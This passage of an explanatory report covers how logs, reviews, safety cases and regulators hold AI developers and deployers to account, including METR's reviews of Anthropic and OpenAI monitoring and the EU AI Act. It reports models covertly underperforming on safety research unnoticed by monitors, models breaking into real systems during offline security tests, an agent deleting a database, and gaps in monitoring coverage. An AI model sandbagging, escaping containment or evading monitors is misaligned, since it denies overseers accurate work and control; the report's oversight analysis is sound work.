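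For reviews, the bank should allow the entry "no person read this change". It looks bad, but it is more useful to an investigator than the name of someone who approved the change without reading it. It also lets the bank decide how to use its reviewers' limited time. A person should read a change to the affordability formula, but probably doesn't need to read a change to the colour of a menu.

Recording the model's version lets a company do something like a product recall. If the bank learns in November that one version tends to mishandle income data, it can list every change that version made and pick out those that only another model reviewed. An AI company also needs to link each change to the training runs that used it, because its code helps to make the next model. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic said in its filing of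 26 October that misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intend, could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems or the training of future models. Without that link, the company could repair the code and still not know which models to re-examine.

Some faults may not show up as errors. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so, and that its monitors mostly missed this.

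### Reviews, safety cases and halts

OpenAI has changed its internal controls several times since the summer. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its main safety document, most of which dated from 2023. Chief executive Sam Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

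In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI sets out the rules that followed. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The move to staff use matters more than it once did because the model then starts to write the company's code. If a developer reviewed models only before release, each model would have worked on its successor before it was reviewed.

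OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written them for decades. A safety case exposes gaps better than a list of test scores because a reader can ask what supports each claim. For example, the evidence that monitors watch every agent session has to include a count of sessions from the system that starts them.

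OpenAI can also halt work centrally. It says the system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. To verify that, a reviewer would need the time of the order and the time of the last output for every job. Even a halt that fast can come too late. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, and a person or program has to notice a problem before ordering a halt. Halts are better suited to long training runs that have begun to go wrong. For single destructive actions, OpenAI has to depend on containment, and it now runs frontier training without live internet access.

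eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that all this monitoring takes 20% more computing during development.

Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. In its more guarded October filing, Anthropic concedes that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. It also concedes that AI systems assigned to assess other models have themselves misbehaved, which bears directly on using Claude to review Claude's code. By then Anthropic had suspended certain evaluations and some higher-risk training environments, after its models got into outside companies' systems during security tests.

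Most of these controls are voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, covers its released models, but covers internal use only in some cases where a model might circumvent oversight. The advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic's equivalent for having no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company needs the flexibility. He may be right that fixed rules would become outdated, but without them outsiders can't hold the company to much, and have to judge its controls from what it chooses to show them.

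### What METR could see

Anthropic publishes a risk report every few months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. The report argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the skill to do harm unnoticed), that severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely to run through all their behaviour, and that monitoring and blocking would probably limit most of the remaining harm. The controls include automated monitoring after the event, reviews of proposed code changes, and sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what an agent can reach).

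Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers say Anthropic's comments led to minor changes and did not change their conclusions.

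Their best guess was that Anthropic is right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. This is only limited reassurance, since the argument from capability gets weaker with every new model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

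Jurkovic and colleagues saw the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published one. These examples led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have come away with too good an impression of the monitoring. The published version does disclose some failures. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among its topics an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

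Even so, the reviewers were reading Anthropic's account of its monitoring. They could not pick fifty agent sessions at random and check whether a monitor had covered each one. An earlier METR review shows why the underlying material matters. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about what the model could do. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and it thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report.

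Three reviews from the autumn of 2026 show how much the terms of access vary:

| Subject | What the reviewers could use | Control over publication | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's case on misalignment (20 October) | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact | The full review |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents (22 October) | Internal code and documents, and some technical staff | OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers could not independently disclose its redactions | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
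| AI's effect on Anthropic's research (5 November) | The private risk report, unreleased models' scores, and interviews with researchers | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had | METR's conclusions, without most of the evidence it found most informative |

The OpenAI review was a pilot by METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, with one researcher from each. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Reviewers who find a fault need to return to check the repair, and the pilot had ended on 11 August.

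The November reviewers had far more information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same project, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The public can't retrace much of that reasoning. Anthropic described its redactions as protecting information that could help other developers go faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

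Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that a public account of what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap. The argument is reasonable, though it also suits a company with competitors. That makes METR's right to disclose redactions very important. It lets METR tell readers of the November assessment that evidence is missing and which conclusions depend on it, whereas readers of the OpenAI summary can't tell whether OpenAI took anything out.

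Preparing records for outside reviewers can also uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used an agent for the search and disclosed three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

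Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. This search is much stronger evidence than the first, though it still depends on a filter that discarded 98% of the transcripts and on Claude's judgement of Claude's behaviour. METR could test both by drawing its own sample from the discarded transcripts, but only if Anthropic agreed, because METR has no legal power to insist.

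## How do regulators and auditors use the logs?

METR sees only what the companies agree to show it, whereas a public authority can demand records. The EU's AI Act gives national authorities this power over high-risk systems, but for software that helps decide promotions, the duty to hand over logs starts only on 2 December 2027. No authority has yet used logs obtained this way to decide a case, so the complaint below is invented.

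### A rejected promotion

A company uses ranking software like the system in AESIA's example to help decide whom to promote. The vendor first sold the product a few days after the high-risk rules took effect, so the rules apply to it in full. On 18 January 2028, the software gives a payroll analyst 61 points out of 100. An HR reviewer leaves the score unchanged, and on 25 January the analyst's manager turns her down for promotion. The analyst recently took 14 months of parental leave and suspects this lowered her score.

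She can start with her employer. Under Article 86 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, people who believe that a significant decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not entitle her to the log. Her employer might reply that the software supported the assessment and that the manager found her experience insufficient, and she would learn little from that about how the software affected the decision.

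She then complains to her country's market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act there. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain, as the European Commission's *Recital 170* confirms, so a colleague or a trade union could do so too. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act sets no deadline for dealing with them.

Each country chooses its own authorities. Romania has given the main role to its communications regulator, according to Mondaq (2026), but was still preparing the national legislation in July. In finance, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the financial supervisor takes over only when a firm uses the AI in direct connection with its financial services. If the analyst worked for a bank, her complaint would normally go to the general authority. A complaint about BankGPT would go to the bank's financial supervisor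 if BankGPT counts as high-risk.

### Who has to hand over the log

An authority starts by sending the provider a reasoned request. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 21*, the provider must then supply the documents that show its system meets the requirements, in a language the authority can easily understand. It must also give access to the system's automatically generated logs, "to the extent such logs are under their control".

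In this case the employer runs the software on its own servers and the vendor controls no logs, so the authority has to turn to the employer. Article 74 applies the EU's general market surveillance powers to everyone with duties under the Act, including deployers, so the authority can demand the log from the employer or inspect its premises. A request that names only the vendor could waste several weeks.

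Article 21 also doesn't specify a file format. A company could send its log as 2,000 printed pages, which the authority would have to turn back into data before searching.

Equality bodies may want the same records. The original Act let them ask companies directly, but under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they now ask the market surveillance authority. The authority must provide the records in machine-readable form and get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. Equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws, so the change matters most where those powers are weak.

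The authority can see much more than the log. Article 74 gives it full access to the vendor's documentation and to the data the vendor used to train, validate and test the system. The authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and only after tests based on the vendor's data and documents have failed to settle the matter. Even then, the code might not explain the analyst's score, because most of a learned model's behaviour depends on its trained weights, which the article does not mention.

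### What the entries answer

| The authority's question | What the log shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which system scored her? | Ranking model 2.3 with settings file 9 | Whether these are the files the vendor tested, which a checksum can settle |
| What information did it use? | Candidate profile 311, from the HR database | Whether the profile was accurate, which the analyst may know best |
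| What did it recommend? | 61 points, on 18 January at 10:42 | Why it gave 61, which takes testing |
| Did a person check? | HR reviewer 14 opened the file for 40 seconds and kept the score | Whether the reviewer thought about the case, which takes an interview |
| Who decided, and why? | The manager's rejection on 25 January, with the reason "insufficient experience" | Whether that was the real reason, which takes an interview and a comparison with other candidates |
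| Did women do worse? | Every candidate's score and result | Each candidate's gender, which is in HR's own files |

The log includes the manager's reason only because this employer added a field for it. If the log held only the automatic entries, the authority would have to ask the manager for the reason months later.

In an interview, the authority might ask the reviewer how many files they opened that morning, what training they had, and what would have made them change a score. The authority can then check the answers against the log. If the reviewer claims to read every file in full but handled 90 files an hour, the authority has good reason to doubt the claim.

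**Testing.** The authority asks the vendor to run the same model and settings on profile 311 again. If the result is 61, the log entry is probably genuine. The vendor then replaces the 14 months of leave with ordinary work, changing nothing else, and the score rises to 72. The authority now has evidence that the leave lowered the analyst's score by 11 points. This test works only if somebody has kept model 2.3 and its settings. With a language model, whose answers can vary, the vendor would have to repeat both runs many times and compare the averages.

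**Statistics.** Suppose the company considered 240 men and 160 women, and promoted 48 men and 20 women. The promotion rates are 20% and 12.5%, and the second divided by the first is 0.625. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But if gender made no difference, a gap at least this wide in either direction would still arise by chance in about one promotion round in twenty. The log from last year's round, if the company still has it, would help show whether the gap is due to chance.

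### Does the order of events show the cause?

The log is good evidence of sequence, version and authority. It shows that the software gave the score before the manager decided, that model 2.3 produced the score, and that the rejection came from the manager's account. This evidence is reliable only if the clocks of the HR database and the ranking software agree, the version name refers to only one set of files, and nobody else could have used the manager's login.

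These facts do not show that the score caused the rejection. The manager may have chosen another candidate in December and opened the ranking only because the procedure required it. The second run showed that the leave lowered the score, but the authority would still need to know whether 72 points would have changed the manager's decision.

The order of events is more useful for ruling explanations out. If the employer blames a faulty update, but the log dates the update to 20 January, the update cannot explain a score from 18 January. Where a fixed rule makes the decision, the log can come close to showing a cause. If the software automatically rejected everyone below 65 points, the score and the version of the rule would explain the rejection, but not why the score was 61.

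In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, used the car's recorded data in its investigation. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then changed its classification of her several times, between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Investigators had to understand the software's design to see that this mattered because, after each change, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The evidence for this came from a camera inside the car and the records of a streaming service, not from the driving system's log.

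A log also cannot show that a decision was right, because nobody will ever observe how the analyst would have done in the job she didn't get. It can help a reviewer check whether the company applied its own criteria consistently. The reviewer can also ask whether 14 months of leave should count against anyone, but that is a question of law and fairness.

Under EU law on equal treatment of men and women at work, once an employee establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, the EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to a pay system whose workings employees could not see. An employer without a usable log could therefore be worse off in court than one whose log contains unfavorable entries.

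### What the vendor has to find and report itself

The authority learns of some problems only because companies look for them. Article 72 requires vendors to monitor their products after release, which could reveal problems no single employer can see, because a vendor can draw on data from all of them. A gap between men and women at one company may be chance, but the same gap at 30 companies probably isn't. The European Commission's *Article 72* page says that deployers "may" provide such data, so vendors should write data sharing into their contracts. The 2026 amendment changed only the paragraph on monitoring plans, making the Commission's template voluntary. This gives vendors less work, but an authority that compares several vendors' plans will have to deal with several formats.

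Under Article 73, which the amendment left unchanged, a provider has to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused it. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

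A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so proven discrimination by the ranking software would count. It is much less clear when a company has to treat a suspicion as a serious incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about what makes an incident serious. If the software's own monitor logged an alert on 26 January that the software was promoting one gender unusually often, the authority could cite that entry as evidence of when the company knew. The unclear rule therefore gives companies a reason not to run such a monitor.

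After a report, the vendor must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. For example, it could not retrain model 2.3 without telling them and then offer the new version for testing. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform bodies such as the equality body.

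The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should reveal harmful patterns. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) adds that, under the draft, a deployer that cannot reach the provider within 24 hours must report the incident in the provider's place. The guidance was due under the Act by August 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the 2026 amendment.

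*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 August 2026, which the amendment didn't postpone. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so vendors probably have nothing to report under it before then. Even then, medical device manufacturers will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. If an insulin pump gives a fatal dose, the manufacturer reports it under medical device law.

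The largest general-purpose models have separate rules, and these already apply.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Formally in force, with no classified systems to apply it to |
| EU code of practice (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | 15 days for serious harm, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | Voluntary, but the Act itself requires these developers to report without undue delay |
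| California's frontier AI law | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, with a planned start in January 2027 |

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that developers that sign the EU code must report incidents and have processes for tracking, documenting and correcting them, and that these processes apply over a model's whole life, including before release.

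For these developers, logs matter even more than in the promotion case, because some incidents produce no complaints. California's law covers incidents in which a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Only the developer's own records would show this. The reporting deadline runs from discovery, so it does not make developers find incidents sooner. Anthropic took about seven months to find its models' fourth break-in.

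### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission's AI Office supervises some systems by itself. The amended Article 75 gives it two groups:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company, or company group, that made the model
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine

As exceptions to the first group, national authorities still oversee AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, along with certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions.

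This division could put the analyst's case under two authorities. If the vendor had built the ranking software on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the vendor, which has the model, but the national authority would still supervise the employer, which has the log. The national authority can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If the national authority sent the request on 1 March, the answer could arrive as late as 1 July, less than three weeks before the employer may delete the 18 January entry under the six-month minimum.

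The amended text lets the AI Office order a company to keep any data and documents needed to judge compliance. The Office can also order access to a system and an explanation of it. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms, question staff about the documents, and bring in outside experts and auditors. National Law Review compares these powers with those of European competition regulators.

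A company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request for information, but not for ignoring the request. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine. Fines are capped at €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for bad information, and at €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, including those on logs. The cap is the lower of the two amounts for small firms and the higher for larger ones. To force a company to cooperate, the AI Office can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

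The AI Office has five years to impose a fine, but the Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months. If the Office opens a case in the fourth year, the company may have lawfully deleted the evidence long before. A company that wants to defend itself should probably keep at least its approvals and summary statistics for the full five years.

The AI Office has to publish its decisions on fines and binding commitments, so a future decision may show which log entries it relied on. The closest precedent is from the US, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 of using facial recognition recklessly to look for shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system had sent more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country, all for the same person in its database. Staff in any one store could not have seen that pattern. Rite Aid settled,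 so no court tested the evidence, and the records came from an ordinary investigation rather than a duty to keep AI logs.

### Questions from a financial supervisor

A financial supervisor examines firms regularly, so it doesn't have to wait for a complaint. IOSCO's toolkit gives it a common set of subjects to cover. Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 6 2026* (2026) lists four: governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting. IOSCO has also issued a separate extract for on-site inspections. Mondaq summarises how supervisors may judge a system's risk, and an examiner could use that summary to ask the mortgage bank three questions.

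**How complex is the system?** IOSCO warns that complex systems make it harder to find the root cause of an incident. The bank can answer with BankGPT's versions, data sources and test results. An examiner would notice that questions on suitability are missing.

**If something goes wrong, will a person notice and fix it before anyone suffers harm?** On this question, the log is evidence against the bank. The conversation behind the complaint took place on 14 April, but the risk team didn't open the incident until 18 May, 34 days later. IOSCO also wants firms to consider whether the people overseeing a system like BankGPT understand its limits. The log can't show that, so an examiner has to interview them.

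**How severe could the harm be?** The log is most useful here because it shows who might have received the same bad advice. The assistant went from 5% of users to all users on 2 March, so the bank knows to check the 77 days of conversations when everyone had access, not only the one that led to the complaint.

IOSCO also worries about many firms relying on the same AI supplier. A supervisor cannot see this from one bank's log, but if it collected the model names from 40 banks, it could find that 30 of them depend on the same model. The power to demand those names comes from each country's financial laws. IOSCO now plans to review what firms do in practice, and the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) says that this review will cover record-keeping and reporting.

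### How AI audits have worked so far

New York City has had compulsory audits of hiring and promotion software for longer than anywhere else. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use this software to have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, to publish a summary of the audit, and to notify candidates. The auditor compares groups' success rates, much as in the calculation for the analyst's company, but does not have to trace individual decisions.

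Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for published audit reports and notices. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software falls under the law, so these low numbers do not prove that the others broke it. An outsider can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that doesn't use a tool the law covers.

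Enforcement has been weak as well. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. A law that relies on complaints works only if people know that software affected them, and many candidates don't.

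Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, a study of the same law. They heard that auditors had trouble getting data, even when an employer had hired them, and that there was wide disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor. Logs could help with the data problem, provided the law gave auditors a right to them.

Better software alone is unlikely to solve this. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025), Ojewale, working with a different team, interviewed 35 audit practitioners and examined 435 audit tools. Many of the tools help set standards or evaluate a model, but far fewer help people discover harms or act on what an audit finds. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send questions to a system will miss problems, and that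 they also need access to its internal workings, documentation and data. Their paper reviews technical research and does not compare real audits.

None of these studies tested whether auditors with good logs reach better conclusions than auditors without them. An experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could plant known faults in a promotion system, give half the auditors its log and the other half only its documents, and count the faults each group finds.

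### Is it just more paperwork?

Some critics think the AI Act already requires too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to "overregulation" and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". The vendor of the promotion software has to write technical documentation, a monitoring plan and incident procedures, none of which makes the scores fairer. The accounting scholar Michael Power made a broader version of this objection in *The Audit Society* (1997), which argues that audits can become rituals that check a company's paperwork on its controls instead of the work itself.

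Another criticism is that the rules move scrutiny from outsiders to the provider. The provider decides what to log, monitors its own product, and makes the first judgement on whether an incident is serious. It also assesses its own compliance before the sale, because biometric systems are the only sensitive use listed in the Act that currently involves outside assessors. The 2026 amendment reduced outside scrutiny slightly further. A provider that claims an exemption from the high-risk rules still has to register in an EU database, but no longer has to summarise its reasons there.

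A log that an authority can demand, with fines for false answers, gives outsiders more to scrutinise than they had before, even though the company wrote it. Ojewale and colleagues write that outside audits have exposed real discrimination, but that the auditors usually saw little of the companies' processes and logs. The New York students looked at 391 employers from outside and could not tell which ones were breaking the law.

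This reply depends on authorities using their powers. If they only ask whether a monitoring plan exists, Power's objection will apply in full, and companies will learn to produce good plans. An authority could instead pick 20 promotion decisions at random, ask for the complete record of each within a week, and rerun a few of them itself. Vendors and employers with working logs could comply without much trouble, but those that had only written the documents could not, so the authority could tell them apart without reading the documents.

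## How can logs be kept without exposing the people in them?

An authority that asks for the complete record of 20 promotion decisions will receive 20 people's work histories, scores and assessors' comments. It will also receive the dates of the payroll analyst's parental leave, which it needs to test whether the leave lowered her score. But the other 19 candidates never complained, and some might not want a regulator to read their files.

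The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits what the employer may hold about all 20. A company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and must delete that data when it no longer needs it. People can also ask a company to correct or erase their data. An auditor, however, would prefer to have every prompt, input and output, unchanged, for as long as anyone might ask questions.

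Personal data builds up quickly in logs. AESIA gives an example of a log for a system that checks attendance at work by recognising employees' faces. Each entry records an image of the face, the person identified, the camera and the place. In a factory where 500 people clock in and out 220 days a year, that makes 220,000 face images. AESIA wants the log to help show that the system doesn't discriminate. That is a good reason to keep some of the images, but hardly all of them.

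### Which rule gives way

Data protection law takes precedence over the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. If a national law required employers to delete face images after 30 days, the 30-day limit would apply. The GDPR itself doesn't set a number of days. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, argues that companies can therefore cite the six-month minimum when they have to show that keeping a log was necessary. Companies can't use that argument until the logging duties take effect.

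The GDPR also lets a company refuse an erasure request if another EU law obliges it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. In 2028 the employer could probably keep a candidate's score and the model version for six months even if the candidate asked it to erase them. It would have a weaker case for keeping the assessors' free-text comments. Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't list the fields a promotion log needs, so an employer that stores everything can't claim that the Act required it to. After six months, the employer needs its own reason to keep any of the data.

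IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, were preparing joint guidelines on combining the two laws and might adopt a final version by the end of the year.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats agents' logs as a safeguard because they deter abuse and let people trace what happened to someone's data. It also treats them as a danger because they can turn into "hyper-surveillance" or be used to train models.

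The AEPD warns that when several agents, such as those for payroll, sick leave and customer complaints, share one language model, the model's log gathers personal data from all of them in one place, possibly on another company's servers. It therefore recommends that the shared model log only the origin and type of each request. Each business process would keep the content in its own log, with its own deletion dates.

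The same guidance asks companies to record the inputs to a decision and the intermediate steps of the agent's reasoning, so that someone can repeat the decision. A company can keep these records without exposing people only if it separates the sensitive content from the rest of the log or protects it in some other way.

### What each safeguard costs the reviewer

Suppose the customer who complained about BankGPT had told it that she was expecting a child and getting divorced. The bank has four main ways to protect that conversation.

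It could keep **metadata only**, meaning the time, the model version, the template, the tools called and the length of each message. Reviewers would then know which template was live, but not what BankGPT recommended, so they couldn't tell whether her complaint was justified. Metadata can also reveal private information. If an employee's agent calls a tool named "book_oncology_appointment", the log reveals a probable illness even though it contains no message text.

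With **redaction**, software removes names, account numbers and similar details before it writes the entry. This works well for account numbers, which have a fixed format, but it is bad at catching identifying details in a sentence like "my husband runs the bakery opposite the station". Redaction can also destroy evidence. If ranking software marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names, nobody can discover that from a log without names. Consistent codes such as "Person 17" are better than blanks because a reviewer can still follow one person through the log, but somebody then has to guard the list that links codes to names.

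A redacted log is rarely anonymous in the legal sense. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) summarises three tests that the EDPB proposed in July. The data must not contain a combination of details unique to one person, let anyone link a record to the same person's record elsewhere, or let anyone draw a specific conclusion about a person. A mortgage conversation that includes an income, a postcode and a pregnancy will usually fail the first test. A company whose data fails any of the tests has to examine the risk of identification more closely. The tests come from a draft, EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October.

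Under the draft, coded data can be anonymous for a recipient who has no access to the list of names. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains an exception for suppliers that handle data on the bank's instructions, such as the provider of a rented log platform. If the bank can identify the customer, the log is personal data for the supplier too.

The bank could also use **separate stores**. The audit trail would hold times, versions, approvals and a fingerprint of each conversation, and most reviewers would see nothing else. The conversations themselves would go into a second store, which staff could open only with a complaint number and a colleague's agreement. This option loses the least evidence. However, the conversations still exist, so a thief could steal them or a court could order the bank to hand them over.

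The last option is **encryption with a key for each person**, which engineers sometimes call crypto-shredding:

1. The software creates a random key for the customer and keeps it outside the log.
2. It encrypts each of her messages with that key.
3. It computes the entry's hash from the encrypted message c<sub>i</sub>, not the readable one: h<sub>i</sub> = H(c<sub>i</sub> ‖ h<sub>i−1</sub>).
4. If she asks for erasure and the bank has no ground to refuse, the bank destroys her key and logs that it did so.

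Nobody can read her messages after that, but the encrypted text stays in place, so every hash still matches and an auditor can verify the whole chain. If the bank had removed the messages instead, verification would fail at the first gap, and the auditor couldn't easily tell a lawful erasure from tampering.

Once the bank destroys the key and every backup of it, it loses the conversation for good, including any part that would have helped its defence. In draft guidelines on blockchains, the EDPB (2025) warned that encrypted data is still personal data, and that destroying the key works only until someone breaks the encryption, or not at all if the key has leaked. A conversation may also include information about other people. If the customer's husband asks the bank to erase what she wrote about him, destroying her key would erase her evidence too.

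The EDPB adopted its final blockchain guidelines in July 2026. According to El Derecho's *El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices*, they suggest honouring erasure requests by destroying encryption keys or deleting data stored outside the chain. But PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) notes that they advise against putting personal data on a blockchain at all, even encrypted or hashed. A bank's own log is easier to manage than a blockchain because the bank can delete old files. Still, the safest design combines key destruction and deletion outside the chain, with encrypted conversations in a separate store and only their fingerprints in the chain.

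### Why a hash does not hide a phone number

Those fingerprints, or hashes, also need protection. The EDPB's plain-language summary, *Use of blockchains* (2025), states that once a company has deleted the data behind a hash, "the proof alone can't be used to identify anyone". This is true only if nobody can guess the data.

Suppose the online shop logs the SHA-256 hash of each customer's phone number instead of the number. Nobody can run the function backwards, but a thief can hash every possible number and look for matches. There are 10<sup>10</sup> ten-digit numbers. At a billion guesses a second, which a good graphics card exceeds, trying them all takes 10 seconds. The thief can then identify every customer in the log. Hashed dates of birth are even easier to recover, since a century has only about 36,500 days.

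The usual remedy is to add a random value, called a salt, before hashing. If the shop stores each salt beside its hash, the thief has to repeat the ten-second search for every customer. On one card, that takes about 116 days for a million customers, but less than a day if the thief targets only a few thousand. If the salt is secret and 256 bits long, the thief would have to try about 10<sup>77</sup> values for each customer, which is infeasible.

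This is why the EDPB's draft considered plain hashes generally insufficient on a public blockchain and recommended hashes with a secret key or salt, stored confidentially elsewhere. It still classed the salted hash as personal data. During the consultation, Athenas Zephyr Consulting asked whether the hash becomes anonymous once the key is gone. According to PPC Land, the final text requires a company to erase all off-chain data that could lead back to the person, and nothing on the chain may identify the person directly. A company that deletes both the conversation and its salt therefore has a good argument that the remaining hash is anonymous, but no guarantee.

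Ojewale and colleagues' library logs hashes of questions and answers to protect privacy. Free text is usually harder to guess than a phone number, but an answer of "yes" or a score between 0 and 100 is easy to guess, so anyone who copies that approach should add a secret salt to each question and answer before hashing it. An access token like the one in the PocketOS case needs no salt because it is long and random.

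### Chat logs as evidence in someone else's lawsuit

A court order can override even a carefully designed deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted on a going forward basis" (quoted in TechRound, 2025). The order covered API data and chats that users had deleted, as The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data* reported. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order did not cover Enterprise customers or API customers with zero-retention agreements.

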